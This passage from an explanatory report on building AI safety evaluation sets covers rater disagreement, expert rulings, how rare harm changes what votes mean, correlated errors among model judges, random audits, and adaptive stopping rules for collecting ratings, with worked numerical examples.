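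The procedure is cheap because only 2.8% of images reach the expensive stage, but the researchers didn't check its labels against adjudicated human ones. In a separate test, two experts trained in the policy disagreed on 24 of 100 images that the method had selected as difficult and on 17 of 100 ordinary ones. The difference could be due to chance, but both figures suggest that people remain divided on many images that the pipeline would give a single label. The raters also come from one model family, so they may agree because they share blind spots.

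### Whether an expert's ruling is right

An expert can consistently apply a policy that is wrong, and another expert might apply it differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to score 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a safety team would most want a reliable answer.

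The differences were also systematic, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical priorities: one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Hiring any one of them would have produced consistent labels, but those labels would have depended on who was hired. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the scores hides principled disagreement, and they recommend preserving that disagreement.

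Three psychiatrists are too few to show how divided the profession is. The task was also broader than a typical ruling, because they scored general qualities of a reply instead of deciding whether it broke a specific rule. More specific rules might have led them to agree more, although someone would first have had to choose among their priorities.

Defenders of expert rulings can reply that many safety sets are meant to measure compliance with a developer's own policy. The person responsible for that policy has the authority to say what it means, and a crowd of raters does not. Such a ruling supports the claim that a model broke the policy, but showing that the model harmed someone, or that the policy protects people, takes other evidence. The reply is persuasive as long as the developer reports the result as a rate of policy violations.

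### What discussion does to the votes

Discussion can reveal facts that a vote would miss. In two of the driving scenes that Sun and colleagues describe, some annotators overlooked a small deviation towards traffic cones or over the centre line, or thought it too small to matter. A colleague who had used the magnifier could have pointed it out.

Raters who have discussed an item no longer provide independent evidence. When three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If two of them always adopt the first speaker's view, the three agree on every item and are right only 70% of the time. A formula that treats their votes as independent would greatly overstate the chance that they are right. The same problem may affect the 27 images that Liu and colleagues' raters settled on a second vote, since the raters could have corrected a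 mistake or just given in to the majority.

The solution is to record every rater's label before any discussion, as *AURA-Eval* does. The team can then estimate reliability from these labels and count the outcome of the discussion as one decision, however many people took part.

### What happens when disputed items disappear

Removing disputed items makes a test easier, because items people disagree on also tend to be hard for models. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether annotators would see an added danger. The larger of two small models had an accuracy of 72% on the test scenes, which rose to 100% after the researchers removed the scenes on which annotators disagreed.

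The published percentages are consistent with a test of 25 scenes cut to 14, so the perfect score is weak evidence of the classifier's ability. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the original error to ambiguity in the human labels. That may be right, but a classifier that fails on difficult scenes would show the same improvement when those scenes were removed. Separating the two explanations would require finding out which of the removed scenes had a clear answer that some annotators had missed.

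Keeping only the items on which automated judges agree has a similar effect. On the safety items in *AURA-Eval*, the majority label from five language-model judges matched the human reference label 78.6% of the time. Reporting only the 38 items where all five judges agreed would have raised that figure to 97.4%. On the other 46 items, it was 63.0%.

The team has to remove any scenario that doesn't contain enough information to judge an action, because no label for it can be right and keeping it only adds noise. If careful people judge a reply differently, the team should still keep the item in the published set, because a deployed model will encounter such cases and has to do something. The team can leave these items out of an accuracy score that needs one right answer, but it should report the results on them separately.

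A team that drops items can at least calculate how much this could change its results. *AURA-Eval* lost seven of its 84 action-type items, and the judges matched the human label on 81.6% of the 76 remaining items that had a majority verdict. If the judges had been wrong on all seven missing items, agreement would have been 74.7%. This is a worst case, since several labels were defensible on three of the seven.

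### What to publish

*Data Annotation as Measurement* criticises annotation teams for rarely documenting how they reached their labels. For each item that a person or panel has decided, a safety set should include the ruling, the reason for it, the policy version in force and the original votes.

An entry might read: "Safe. The reply quotes the slur to explain its history, which policy version 3 allows. Votes under version 2: two harmful, one safe." The reason lets other people check the ruling and apply it to similar items. It also shows whether the expert corrected a factual mistake, interpreted an unclear rule or chose between values. Readers need the original votes to see whether the expert confirmed or overruled a unanimous crowd.

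When a rule changes, votes cast under the old wording can't count towards a majority under the new one, though they remain a valid record of how people judged the item under the old rule. The team therefore has to set aside the old ratings for every item in the affected class, including items on which everyone agreed.

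## What changes when harmful outputs are rare

When harmful outputs are rare, an output that two raters both flag as harmful can still have a one in four chance of being safe. Safe outputs are so numerous that even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags, and sometimes both raters wrongly flag the same output.

### What each vote is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item is harmful once the votes are in. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of safety. In the running example, the odds start at 1 to 99. Each "harmful" vote multiplies them by the raters' sensitivity divided by their false-alarm rate, 0.85 / 0.05 = 17. Each "safe" vote multiplies them by 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.158. After h harmful votes and s safe ones,

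odds of harm = (1/99) × 17^h × 0.158^s.

When one rater calls an output harmful, the odds that it is harmful rise to 17/99 = 0.172, a probability of 0.172 / 1.172, or about 15%. This matches the first round of ratings, in which 85 of 580 flags were correct. The probability falls to 2.6% if a second rater calls the output safe and rises to 74% if the second rater also calls it harmful.

The table gives the probability of harm for the same raters at three levels of prevalence, with harmful votes listed first.

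| Votes | 50% of items harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 94% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 1–1 | 73% | 2.6% | 0.27% |
| 2–0 | 99.7% | 74% | 22% |
| 2–1 | 98% | 32% | 4.4% |
| 3–0 | 99.98% | 98% | 83% |
| 0–2 | 2.4% | 0.025% | 0.0025% |

In a benchmark that is half harmful, disagreement is a good sign of a doubtful label. Two "harmful" votes are almost certainly right, while an item with one vote each way could easily be harmful or safe. At 1% prevalence, a "harmful" label based on two matching votes is wrong about 26% of the time, but a "safe" label on a split item is wrong only 2.6% of the time. With these raters, the agreed "harmful" label becomes the less reliable of the two when prevalence falls below about 3.5%. Below about 2.1%, a 2–1 majority for "harmful" is wrong more often than right.

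When harmful outputs are rare, the plain Beta score ranks 1–1 and 2–0 items in the wrong order, giving the first an uncertainty of 0.50 and the second only 0.13. A team in this position needs something like the version by Ipeirotis and colleagues, which adjusts for how common each label is.

The probabilities also depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. If raters flagged 1% of safe outputs instead of 5%, two matching flags would be right 99% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, they would be right 42% of the time. The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate, because nearly every output is safe. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate, because a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about ten harmful ones.

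### Why confirming flags is cheap

A majority of three raters flags about 166 of the 10,000 outputs, of which 94 are harmful. Most of the 72 false alarms have a 2–1 vote. Relabelling every 2–1 flag as safe, the more probable label, would make the safety set worse because it would raise the number of missed harmful outputs from 6 to 39, even though it would roughly halve the total number of wrong labels, from 78 to 40.

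Collecting five more ratings on every flagged item avoids this problem and takes only about 830 ratings. If the majority of all its ratings then decides each flagged item's label, with ties counting as safe, about 93 correct flags and fewer than one false alarm remain. A team that began with two ratings per item and added a third only when the first two disagreed will have used about 21,800 ratings in total, leaving 8,200.

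The team should also relabel the outputs that both of its first two raters flagged. The two raters make the same mistake on 27 outputs, and 25 of those mistakes are false alarms. All 25 are among the 97 outputs that both raters flagged, so the team only has to search those 97 to find them.

### Why finding missed harm is expensive

The six harmful outputs that the majority misses are among 9,834 items labelled safe. The remaining 8,200 ratings are too few to rate each of those items again. Even if the team found the money to do so, one more rating per item would flag about five of the six, along with 491 safe outputs. That is almost 2,000 ratings for each missed harmful output flagged, not counting the work of checking the new flags. Confirming the existing flags corrects one wrong label for about every 12 ratings.

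Disagreement between raters still helps to find missed harms if the raters err independently. About 900 of the items labelled safe have one harmful vote and two safe ones, and they contain nearly four of the six missed harms. Each has only a 0.4% chance of being harmful, but that is about 17 times the chance for an item that both of its raters voted safe. If the team has only votes to go on, these items are the best place to look first.

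### Harm that most raters overlook

The calculations so far assume that every harmful output is equally easy to recognise. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 harmful outputs are hard to spot, such as dangerous medical advice in a reassuring tone, and that each rater misses these 90% of the time. Raters catch the other 90 slightly more often than before, so their average sensitivity is still 0.85.

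Two raters will both miss any given one of the ten difficult outputs with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so about eight of the ten get two "safe" votes, and a policy that relabels only disputed items never revisits them. An uncertainty score based on votes doesn't help either, because about 8,900 harmless outputs have the same two votes.

The team would have trouble noticing the problem from its ratings, because the expected number of disputed items falls by only about a dozen, from 966, while chance typically moves that number by about 30 between batches. To find such outputs, the team has to choose items to check on some basis other than the raters' disagreement.

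### What a random audit can rule out

One such check is to have a careful reviewer rejudge a random sample of the items labelled safe. If a share r of all items labelled safe is harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains no harmful items with probability (1 − r)^1000, which is 5% when r is about 0.3%. So if the reviewer finds no harmful items in the sample, the team can say with 95% confidence only that less than about 0.3% of the items labelled safe are harmful.

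Among 9,834 items, 0.3% is about 29 harmful outputs. The team has correctly flagged about 93, so even if the audit finds no missed harmful outputs, the team could have missed almost a quarter of the total. If only six are missing, the audit will find none of them about half the time. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 labels is a missed harmful output, the team would need to audit about 3,000 items and find none. Auditing suspicious items at a higher, known rate and weighting the results can give a more precise estimate for the same money.

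These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful output. An ordinary rater from the example would wrongly flag about 50 of the 1,000 and miss most of the harmful outputs that are hard to recognise. The audit therefore needs more accurate reviewers than the original labelling did, which makes each audited item more expensive. The advantage of the audit is that every item has a chance of being selected, however strongly the raters agreed on it.

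### When agreement ends the review

Builders of safety evaluation sets differ in how far they trust an undisputed label. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardZoo, a benchmark for guardrails that combines 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets. Three language models from different companies labelled each conversation as safe or unsafe and named any categories of harm. If all three agreed on both, the label was final. This settled 20,133 conversations, and people decided the other 12,327.

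The requirement is stricter than a simple majority, because a conversation still goes to a person if the models all label it "unsafe" but assign it different categories. But models supplied 62% of the labels in a benchmark that the paper describes as human-annotated. Mo and colleagues describe daily random checks of the human annotators' work, but no similar check of the labels on which the models agreed.

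If 1% of those labels are wrong, there are about 200 errors, probably mainly on subjects that all three models handle badly. Financial advice may be one of these, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields. An audit of 300 randomly chosen accepted labels would have been informative, because finding no errors would have put the overall error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. About half of GuardZoo is unsafe, so the sample would also have included plenty of both safe and unsafe labels.

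In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a model to check labels that people had agreed on. Each item contains text and often images. Two annotators independently chose whether an assistant should let the request or answer through, add a warning, ask for more information or refuse. They did not see any model's answer, and they chose the same action for 23,787 of 27,819 items.

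The two people disagreed on the other 4,032 items, which all went to adjudication. So did 932 items on which they agreed but a language model gave a different answer. For each of these 4,964 items, a lead adjudicator and a second model each proposed a label. Three annotators who hadn't worked on the item then voted between the two proposals without knowing the source of either.

The extra check increased the number of adjudications by 23% and reopened about 4% of the labels that people had agreed on. Some of those labels may have been correct and the model wrong. Some of the 932 differences may also have been fairly mild. When the two human annotators disagreed, one chose "allow" and the other "warn" 36% of the time, while they split between "allow" and "refuse" only 2% of the time.

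A similar check could find some of the overlooked outputs in the running example. Suppose a model recognises half of the eight difficult harmful outputs that both raters passed, and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It would flag about 183 of the 8,943 items that both raters called safe, and four of those would be harmful. Sending the flagged items back to ordinary raters would achieve little, because each rater would miss the harmful ones nine times out of ten. Expert rulings, at ten ratings each, would use the equivalent of 1,830 ratings, or about 460 for each harmful output found. That is far fewer than rating everything again would take, and it is within the team's budget. But the check works only if the model and the raters tend to miss different outputs.

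### Two attempts to recheck existing labels

A full recheck can show how many accepted labels are wrong. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents using tools. Software generated each record to be either safe or unsafe, and filters removed implausible ones. Five of the researchers then audited the whole set, with two people reviewing each record and a third resolving disagreements. They changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe.

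An error rate of 0.5% is negligible in a set with 503 safe and 497 unsafe records, but the same errors would matter far more if unsafe outputs were rare. The original process labelled four of the 503 safe records unsafe, or 0.8%. At that rate, a set of 9,900 safe and 100 unsafe outputs would produce about 79 false alarms and 100 correct flags, so 44% of the "unsafe" labels would be wrong. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, and ordinary traffic has no labels that come from a script, but the calculation shows why a low error rate on a balanced benchmark is weak evidence that flags will be reliable in real use.

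The audit may also have missed some errors. Reviewers checked whether the trajectory supported the existing label, and they probably accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves. They revised 67 of the failure-type labels on unsafe records, or about 13%. When three other people independently classified 50 of the unsafe records, they disagreed with the audited failure-type labels 33% of the time. Part of that gap arises because some categories are hard to tell apart, as the researchers acknowledge.

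In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students with some training in language processing relabel 1,275 English prompts from the public dataset WildGuardMix without seeing the original labels. The students wrote down what the user wanted and judged whether each request was harmful. The new labels differed from the originals for 27.5% of the prompts.

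The paper describes 15.2% of prompts originally marked safe as becoming harmful, and 12.3% of those originally marked harmful as becoming safe, but both figures must be shares of all the prompts. If they were separate rates for the two groups, the overall rate would lie between them, but it is 27.5%, which is their sum. The figures for adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, confirm this. Safe-to-harmful changes account for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. Since 70.1% of the selected prompts are adversarial, the weighted average is 0.701 × 18.7 + 0.299 × 7.0 = 15.2.

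The 27.5% doesn't apply to WildGuardMix as a whole either, because Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts, for which three small classifiers together estimated a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The original labels also weren't necessarily wrong whenever the new ones differed. The students agreed moderately with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. If about half of their labels were "harmful", two students would disagree on roughly 22% of the prompts. The difficulty of the prompts could therefore account for most of the 27.5%.

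There is some evidence that the new labels are better. When the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts, using the new labels instead of the old ones raised its average F1 on other safety data from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, but it suggests that a classifier's uncertainty can help identify labels worth rechecking, even when each has only one recorded rating.

### When judges make the same mistakes

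Models are less useful as a second opinion if they all err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven families did this. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On the 319 items where the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% that independence would imply. Kohli summarises this with an effective number of votes,

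n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Sentence comparison differs from safety labelling. A third of the items also came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" are answers that many people would accept. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) includes a test closer to safety labelling, using 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. Together, 32 models estimated the share of people who would call a comment toxic about as accurately as 1.5 randomly chosen people would. The panel was equivalent to 1.7 independent votes when measured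 by its errors against the majority label, and 2.8 when measured by the variety of its errors.

Shared mistakes have a particularly large effect when harm is rare. Suppose the first two raters in the running example have the same individual error rates as before, but their errors have a correlation of 0.39 on both harmful and safe outputs. The probability that both miss a harmful output is then

0.15² + 0.39 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.072,

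so they both miss about seven of the 100 harmful outputs instead of two. Similarly, they both flag about 208 safe outputs instead of 25. Two matching flags would now be right only 27% of the time, down from 74%. Yet the raters would seem more reliable, because the number of disputed items would fall from 966 to about 590. The correlation in this example comes from models on a different task, and human raters may well be more independent. But a team that takes the 74% at face value is relying on an assumption that it has to test.

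A team can reduce the overlap in its judges' errors by choosing the judges carefully. Li, Yu and Li searched for panels of five or seven models that were more accurate, and more varied in their errors, than a panel of the individually best models. Replacing at most two members of that panel was enough on all four of their datasets, and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure of variety by 25% to 56%. The models they added were individually weaker than those they removed but repeated the other members' mistakes less often. Finding such a panel requires a set of items with trusted labels, which should include the rare harms the team is worried about.

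### Testing whether an agreed verdict is stable

A team can also look for signs of weakness in a unanimous verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for verdicts from a panel of models that choose between two answers. It needs no correct labels and combines three measurements:

- how evenly the panel as a whole is divided;
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' answers would predict;
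- how much the verdict tends to shift when the question changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as showing the two answers in reverse order.

Each measurement becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, relative to a reference set of items, and the score is

1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

One high measurement can therefore raise the score even if the judges agree. An item with percentiles of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 scores 0.62, compared with 0.50 for an item in the middle of the range on all three.

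The score ranked errors better than four simpler measures on all five benchmarks, although sometimes only slightly. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the panel's majority was wrong 23% of the time overall and 6% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. On Chatbot Arena, which records people's preferences between chatbot replies, the error rate fell from 34% to just under 20%. None of the benchmarks tested for rare harm. The method also depends on some instability or inconsistency in the judges' answers. If every judge confidently makes the same mistake however the question is worded, the score will be low even though the majority is wrong.

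### Whether models disagree where people do

Disagreement among models is cheap to measure and would be useful if it showed where people disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether it does, using yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. For each task, 13 models and three doctoral students applied the same written rules to 100 texts.

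The researchers measured disagreement among the models by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 at an even split. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed most, the average was 0.075 for texts that they labelled unanimously and 0.250 for texts that divided them. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. One dissenting model out of 13 gives 0.14 and two give 0.26, so even on the texts that divided the students, typically only about two models dissented.

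However, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research by Ni and colleagues in which models generally struggled to predict human disagreement. This may be compatible with the earlier result, since asking a model how much people will disagree is different from checking whether several models give different labels. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier findings that, on safety tasks, models disagree with one another less than people do. A panel of models may therefore agree on an item that would divide human raters.

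Model disagreement therefore seems a reasonable way to find contested items and unclear rules, but it is less suitable for finding harm that everyone overlooks. If models and people are uncertain about the same texts, they may also be confidently wrong about the same ones, and those texts will not show up as disputed.

Nakamura and colleagues call disagreement among models an imperfect proxy for ambiguity. They advise researchers to label a small random sample by hand and revise the rules before concentrating human review on the texts where the models disagree. Once the rules are final, people assess another random sample for ambiguity, and the researchers use it to correct the estimate based on the models' disagreements. A safety team could follow the same order, but if 1% of outputs were harmful, a first sample of 100 would contain no harmful ones more than a third of the time. The team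 would have to add known or suspected harmful outputs to the sample to test its rules on them.

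## How many votes settle a dispute, and when to stop

The number of votes it takes to settle a disputed item depends on how evenly raters in general would divide on it. Suppose a share q of all raters would give the majority answer. After n independent votes, that answer leads by n(2q − 1) votes on average, and the lead has a standard deviation of 2√(nq(1 − q)). The average lead grows in proportion to n and the chance variation only in proportion to √n, so the majority eventually shows. By the normal approximation, the vote gives the majority answer 95% of the time when

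n = 1.645² × 4q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

Close to an even split, the number of votes needed is about 2.7 / (2q − 1)², so halving the distance from an even split quadruples it. The last column shows how many such items the running example's whole budget of 30,000 ratings would settle.

| Share giving the majority answer | Votes for 95% confidence | Items settled by 30,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 6,000 |
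| 70% | 14 | 2,100 |
| 60% | 65 | 460 |
| 55% | 270 | 110 |
| 52% | 1,700 | 18 |
| 50% | no number is enough | 0 |

The figure of 2,400 ratings given earlier for a 52% majority comes from a stricter test, a two-sided interval that excludes one half.

### How near-even items drive the budget

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, worked this out for a whole collection of items. In their model, a share qᵢ of perfectly careful raters would see item i as positive, and each rater reports what they see with some probability p. The score λᵢ = (2qᵢ − 1)² is 1 when all careful raters agree and 0 when they split evenly. The crowd's quality σ² is the average of (2p − 1)² across raters. As in Chen and colleagues' proof, the correct label is the one most of the crowd would give.

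An adaptive scheme uses the votes so far to decide which items get more raters. For m items and a target error rate ε, Khetan and Oh prove that the best adaptive scheme needs a budget proportional to

(m / λσ²) × log(1/ε),

where 1/λ is the average of 1/λᵢ over the items. A scheme that fixes the number of raters per item in advance has to choose a number that is high enough for the hardest items, so its budget depends on the smallest λᵢ instead.

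For example, suppose careful raters are unanimous on half the items and split 75 to 25 on the other half. Then 1/λᵢ is 1 for the unanimous items and 4 for the split ones, for an average of 2.5. Compared with a set in which every item is clear, an adaptive scheme therefore needs 2.5 times the budget, and a fixed scheme needs 4 times the budget.

The adaptive scheme starts with a few raters per item, labels the items whose weighted vote has a large enough lead, and carries the rest into later rounds, each with at least twice as many raters per item. In a simulation with 1,800 items of three difficulty levels, it reached an error rate of 0.2% with 180 ratings per item, while the fixed version needed 360. These numbers are large because 70% of the simulated raters answered at random. The scheme also needs a rough estimate of how difficulty is distributed before it starts, and the proof assumes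 that the average difficulty of the remaining items is always known.

A few near-even items can use most of the budget. Suppose 99% of items are clear, and careful raters split 52 to 48 on the other 1%. The average of 1/λᵢ is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 625 = 7.24. The near-even items multiply the budget by about seven and use 86% of it. A single item on which careful raters split exactly evenly makes λᵢ zero and the required budget infinite.

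The team needs the huge budgets only if it insists on finding the majority answer to every item. Tossing a coin for the near-even 1% would add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. However, the scheme gives every remaining item a label in its last round, and the label doesn't show that the crowd was almost evenly split.

### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

The simplest rule for a single item is to stop when one answer has a large enough lead. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) gives a rule that stops after N votes if the lead is greater than C√N, where a larger constant C makes the rule more cautious. The threshold grows with √N because chance alone typically produces a lead of about √N votes on an evenly split item.

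With C = 1.5, the rule stops at 3–0 because the lead of 3 exceeds the threshold of 1.5 × √3 ≈ 2.6. If the raters disagree early on, voting continues and can stop at 5–1, 7–2 or 8–3. On an item where 80% of raters agree, the average lead reaches the threshold after about six votes. At 60% it takes about 56 votes, and at 52% about 1,400. The number of votes therefore adjusts to each item's difficulty, which doesn't need to be known in advance.

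To choose realistic difficulties for a test, Abraham and colleagues analysed about 3,000 tasks from a commercial crowdsourcing platform, mostly about the relevance of web search results. Each task had at least 50 answers. The gap between the shares of the two most popular answers was spread almost evenly over its range. They then simulated 10,000 two-answer tasks with gaps between 0.05 and 1. Their rule kept the error rate below 5% with fewer than eight workers per task on average.

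The average can be this low because most of the tasks were easy. About one in 20 had a gap below 0.1, meaning less than 55% support for the majority answer. By the calculation above, 95% confidence in the right answer would take more than 270 votes on each of those, so the rule must often have stopped early on them after a chance run of agreeing votes. The 5% error rate is an average over all the tasks, and the rate on nearly evenly split items is much higher. A safety set with more of these items would have more errors or need more votes.

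### Why checking after every vote increases errors

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of votes was fixed in advance. Suppose a team buys 20 votes and declares a majority if an evenly split item would produce such a lopsided result less than 5% of the time. It then needs a split of 15–5 or wider, which an evenly split item produces 4.1% of the time.

If the team applies the same 5% test after every vote and stops as soon as an item passes, it will also stop at 6–0, 8–1, 10–2, 12–3 or 13–4. An evenly split item has a 10.7% chance of reaching one of these scores or 15–5 within 20 votes, because each check is another opportunity for a misleading lead to pass the test. With no limit on votes, the team would eventually declare a majority on every evenly split item.

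The solution is to require a larger lead. In the version of the rule for which Abraham and colleagues prove a guarantee, C grows slowly with the number of votes:

C = √(log(2N² / δ)) for two possible answers,

where δ controls the error rate. The chance of a misleading lead at the Nth vote is then at most proportional to δ/N². Because the sum of 1/N² over all N is finite, the total chance of error stays proportional to δ however long the voting continues. With δ = 0.05, the rule requires a 17–3 split after 20 votes instead of 15–5. Statisticians use similar reasoning to build confidence intervals that remain valid at every check.

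Abraham and colleagues prove that a stopping rule whose error rate never exceeds ρ will stop on an evenly split item with probability at most 2ρ. If an item is almost evenly split, the rule is about equally likely to stop on either side, so about half of its stops are errors and it can't stop often without exceeding its error limit. A rule with an error rate of at most 5% must therefore leave at least 90% of evenly split items open indefinitely, and the team needs another criterion for when to stop buying votes on them.

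### Giving up on hard items and trusting better raters

A later version of the rule, from *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014), stops sooner on hard items. It stops after t votes if the lead is at least C√t − εt. The εt term reduces the required lead by more with each vote, which allows more errors on items whose gap is below ε. With C = 1.5 and ε = 0.2, the required lead peaks at 2.8 votes after 14 votes and falls to zero after 56, so every item has a label by then, even if the raters are still divided.

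Values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best balance of cost and error in their simulations. They also tried the rule on the 800 sentence pairs that Chen and colleagues used. With about six ratings per pair, it nearly matched the error rate of about 11% from using all ten. That is a sensible saving if a wrong label on a divided item matters no more than any other error. A safety team might prefer to stop at the same point but record that the raters were divided.

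The researchers also studied how much better some raters are than others, using 250,000 answers from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. They sorted raters and items into nine groups each. The worst raters' error rate was 4 percentage points higher than the best raters' on the easiest items and 50 points higher on the hardest.

Their weighted rule therefore counts everyone equally at first and gradually shifts weight to better raters. In one version, a good rater's weight grows by 5% with each vote already cast on the item, and a bad rater's shrinks by 5%. The tenth vote on an item counts 1.55 if it comes from a good rater and 0.63 if it comes from a bad one. An item that reaches its tenth vote is probably hard, and rater quality matters most on hard items. In simulations based on the platform's error rates, changing weights did better than fixed weights, which did better than no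 weights.

Weighting votes by rater quality could harm safety labels. Abraham and colleagues measured quality by how often a rater agreed with the majority. A rater who consistently objects to replies that most people accept would get a low score, and their vote would lose influence on the hard items, which are the most likely to be contested. A team can reduce this risk by measuring quality only on items with a clear answer under the policy.

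### A test with a cap on ratings

A team usually limits how many ratings it will buy for one item. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, build that limit into a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. The test keeps a running total, to which each vote adds the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability on a harmful item to its probability on a safe one. With the running example's raters, a "harmful" vote adds ln 17 = 2.83, and a "safe" vote subtracts 1.85. The test stops and labels the item "harmful" when the total reaches an upper threshold, or "safe" when it reaches a lower one.

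Without a cap, the two lines are flat. With a cap of T ratings, they move closer together as votes accumulate and meet at the Tth, when the test must end with a decision. Requiring strong evidence just before the cap makes little sense, because few ratings remain to supply it.

Li and colleagues find the lines by working backwards from the cap of T ratings. At the Tth rating, the expected loss is the probability of choosing the wrong label plus the cost of the ratings. One rating earlier, they compare the expected loss from stopping with the average loss after one more rating, and take the smaller. They repeat this back to the first rating. The adaptive version also chooses which rater to ask, since one rater may be better at recognising harmful items and another at recognising safe ones.

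On the same 800 sentence pairs, the test achieved 92.1% accuracy with 43% of the ratings, compared with 92.9% using all of them. On 108 bird photographs, it achieved 85.7% with 30% of the ratings, compared with 89.1% using all of them. To measure the raters, the researchers collected every available rating for the first quarter of the items, which accounted for most of the ratings used. The remaining items needed about 2.5 ratings each.

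On the same budget, the optimistic knowledge gradient policy of Chen and colleagues reached only 82.5% on the sentence pairs. But Li and colleagues used it only to choose raters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it chooses items.

Capping the number of ratings per item too low makes the test much less accurate. In a simulation with equally common classes, a cap of five ratings gave 85.7% accuracy, and nearly every item reached the cap. A cap of 20 gave 97.7% accuracy and used an average of 14.5 ratings per item.

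### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

The basic version of the test treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A safety team may consider a missed harm much worse than a false alarm. If it is 20 times as bad and p is the probability that an item is harmful, the "safe" label has an expected cost of 20p and the "harmful" label a cost of 1 − p. The team should therefore label the item harmful when

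20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 = 4.8%.

The test can use this threshold directly, because Li and colleagues allow different weights for the two errors. The lines then meet where the probability of harm is 4.8% instead of 50%.

The table follows one output from the running example, where 1% of outputs are harmful, through six votes: harmful, safe, harmful, safe, safe, safe.

| Votes (harmful–safe) | Probability of harm | Label if errors cost the same | Label if a missed harm costs 20 times as much |
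|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 15% | safe | harmful |
| 1–1 | 2.6% | safe | safe |
| 2–1 | 32% | safe | harmful |
| 2–2 | 6.8% | safe | harmful |
| 2–3 | 1.1% | safe | safe |
| 2–4 | 0.2% | safe | safe |

When the two kinds of error are weighted equally, no vote changes the label, so the team gains nothing from the five ratings after the first. The label changes four times when the errors are weighted unequally. The team should also keep its 2–1 flags, because a 32% chance of harm is well above the 4.8% threshold.

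The label now reflects how the team should treat the item, which can differ from what is probably true. A set labelled this way will contain more "harmful" labels than harmful outputs, so the team should store the votes and the estimated probability with each label.

### Settled, contested or out of budget

A rating process needs three final statuses for an item. The item is *settled* if further votes within the budget are too unlikely to change its label. It is *contested* if there is good evidence that careful raters would remain divided. It is *out of budget* if it reaches the cap before the team can tell whether it is settled or contested.

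The probability of harm can't identify contested items, because the calculation assumes that every item is either clearly harmful or clearly safe. If raters in the running example split ten to ten on an output, the formula gives a 99.5% probability of harm, because ten false alarms on a safe output are less likely than ten misses on a harmful one. With enough votes, the formula will label any output harmful with near certainty if more than about 39% of raters flag it. That cutoff comes from the raters' error rates, and nobody chose it as a policy.

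Adding a third kind of item, the contested item, solves much of this problem. Suppose 98% of the outputs are safe, 1% are harmful and 1% are contested, meaning that half of all raters would flag them. An output that splits 2–2 then has a 21% chance of being contested. The chance rises to 55% at 3–3, 84% at 4–4 and 94% at 5–5. If every output in the running example received ten votes, only one or two of the safe or harmful ones would split evenly by chance. Ten votes are therefore often enough to tell a contested item from a safe or harmful one.

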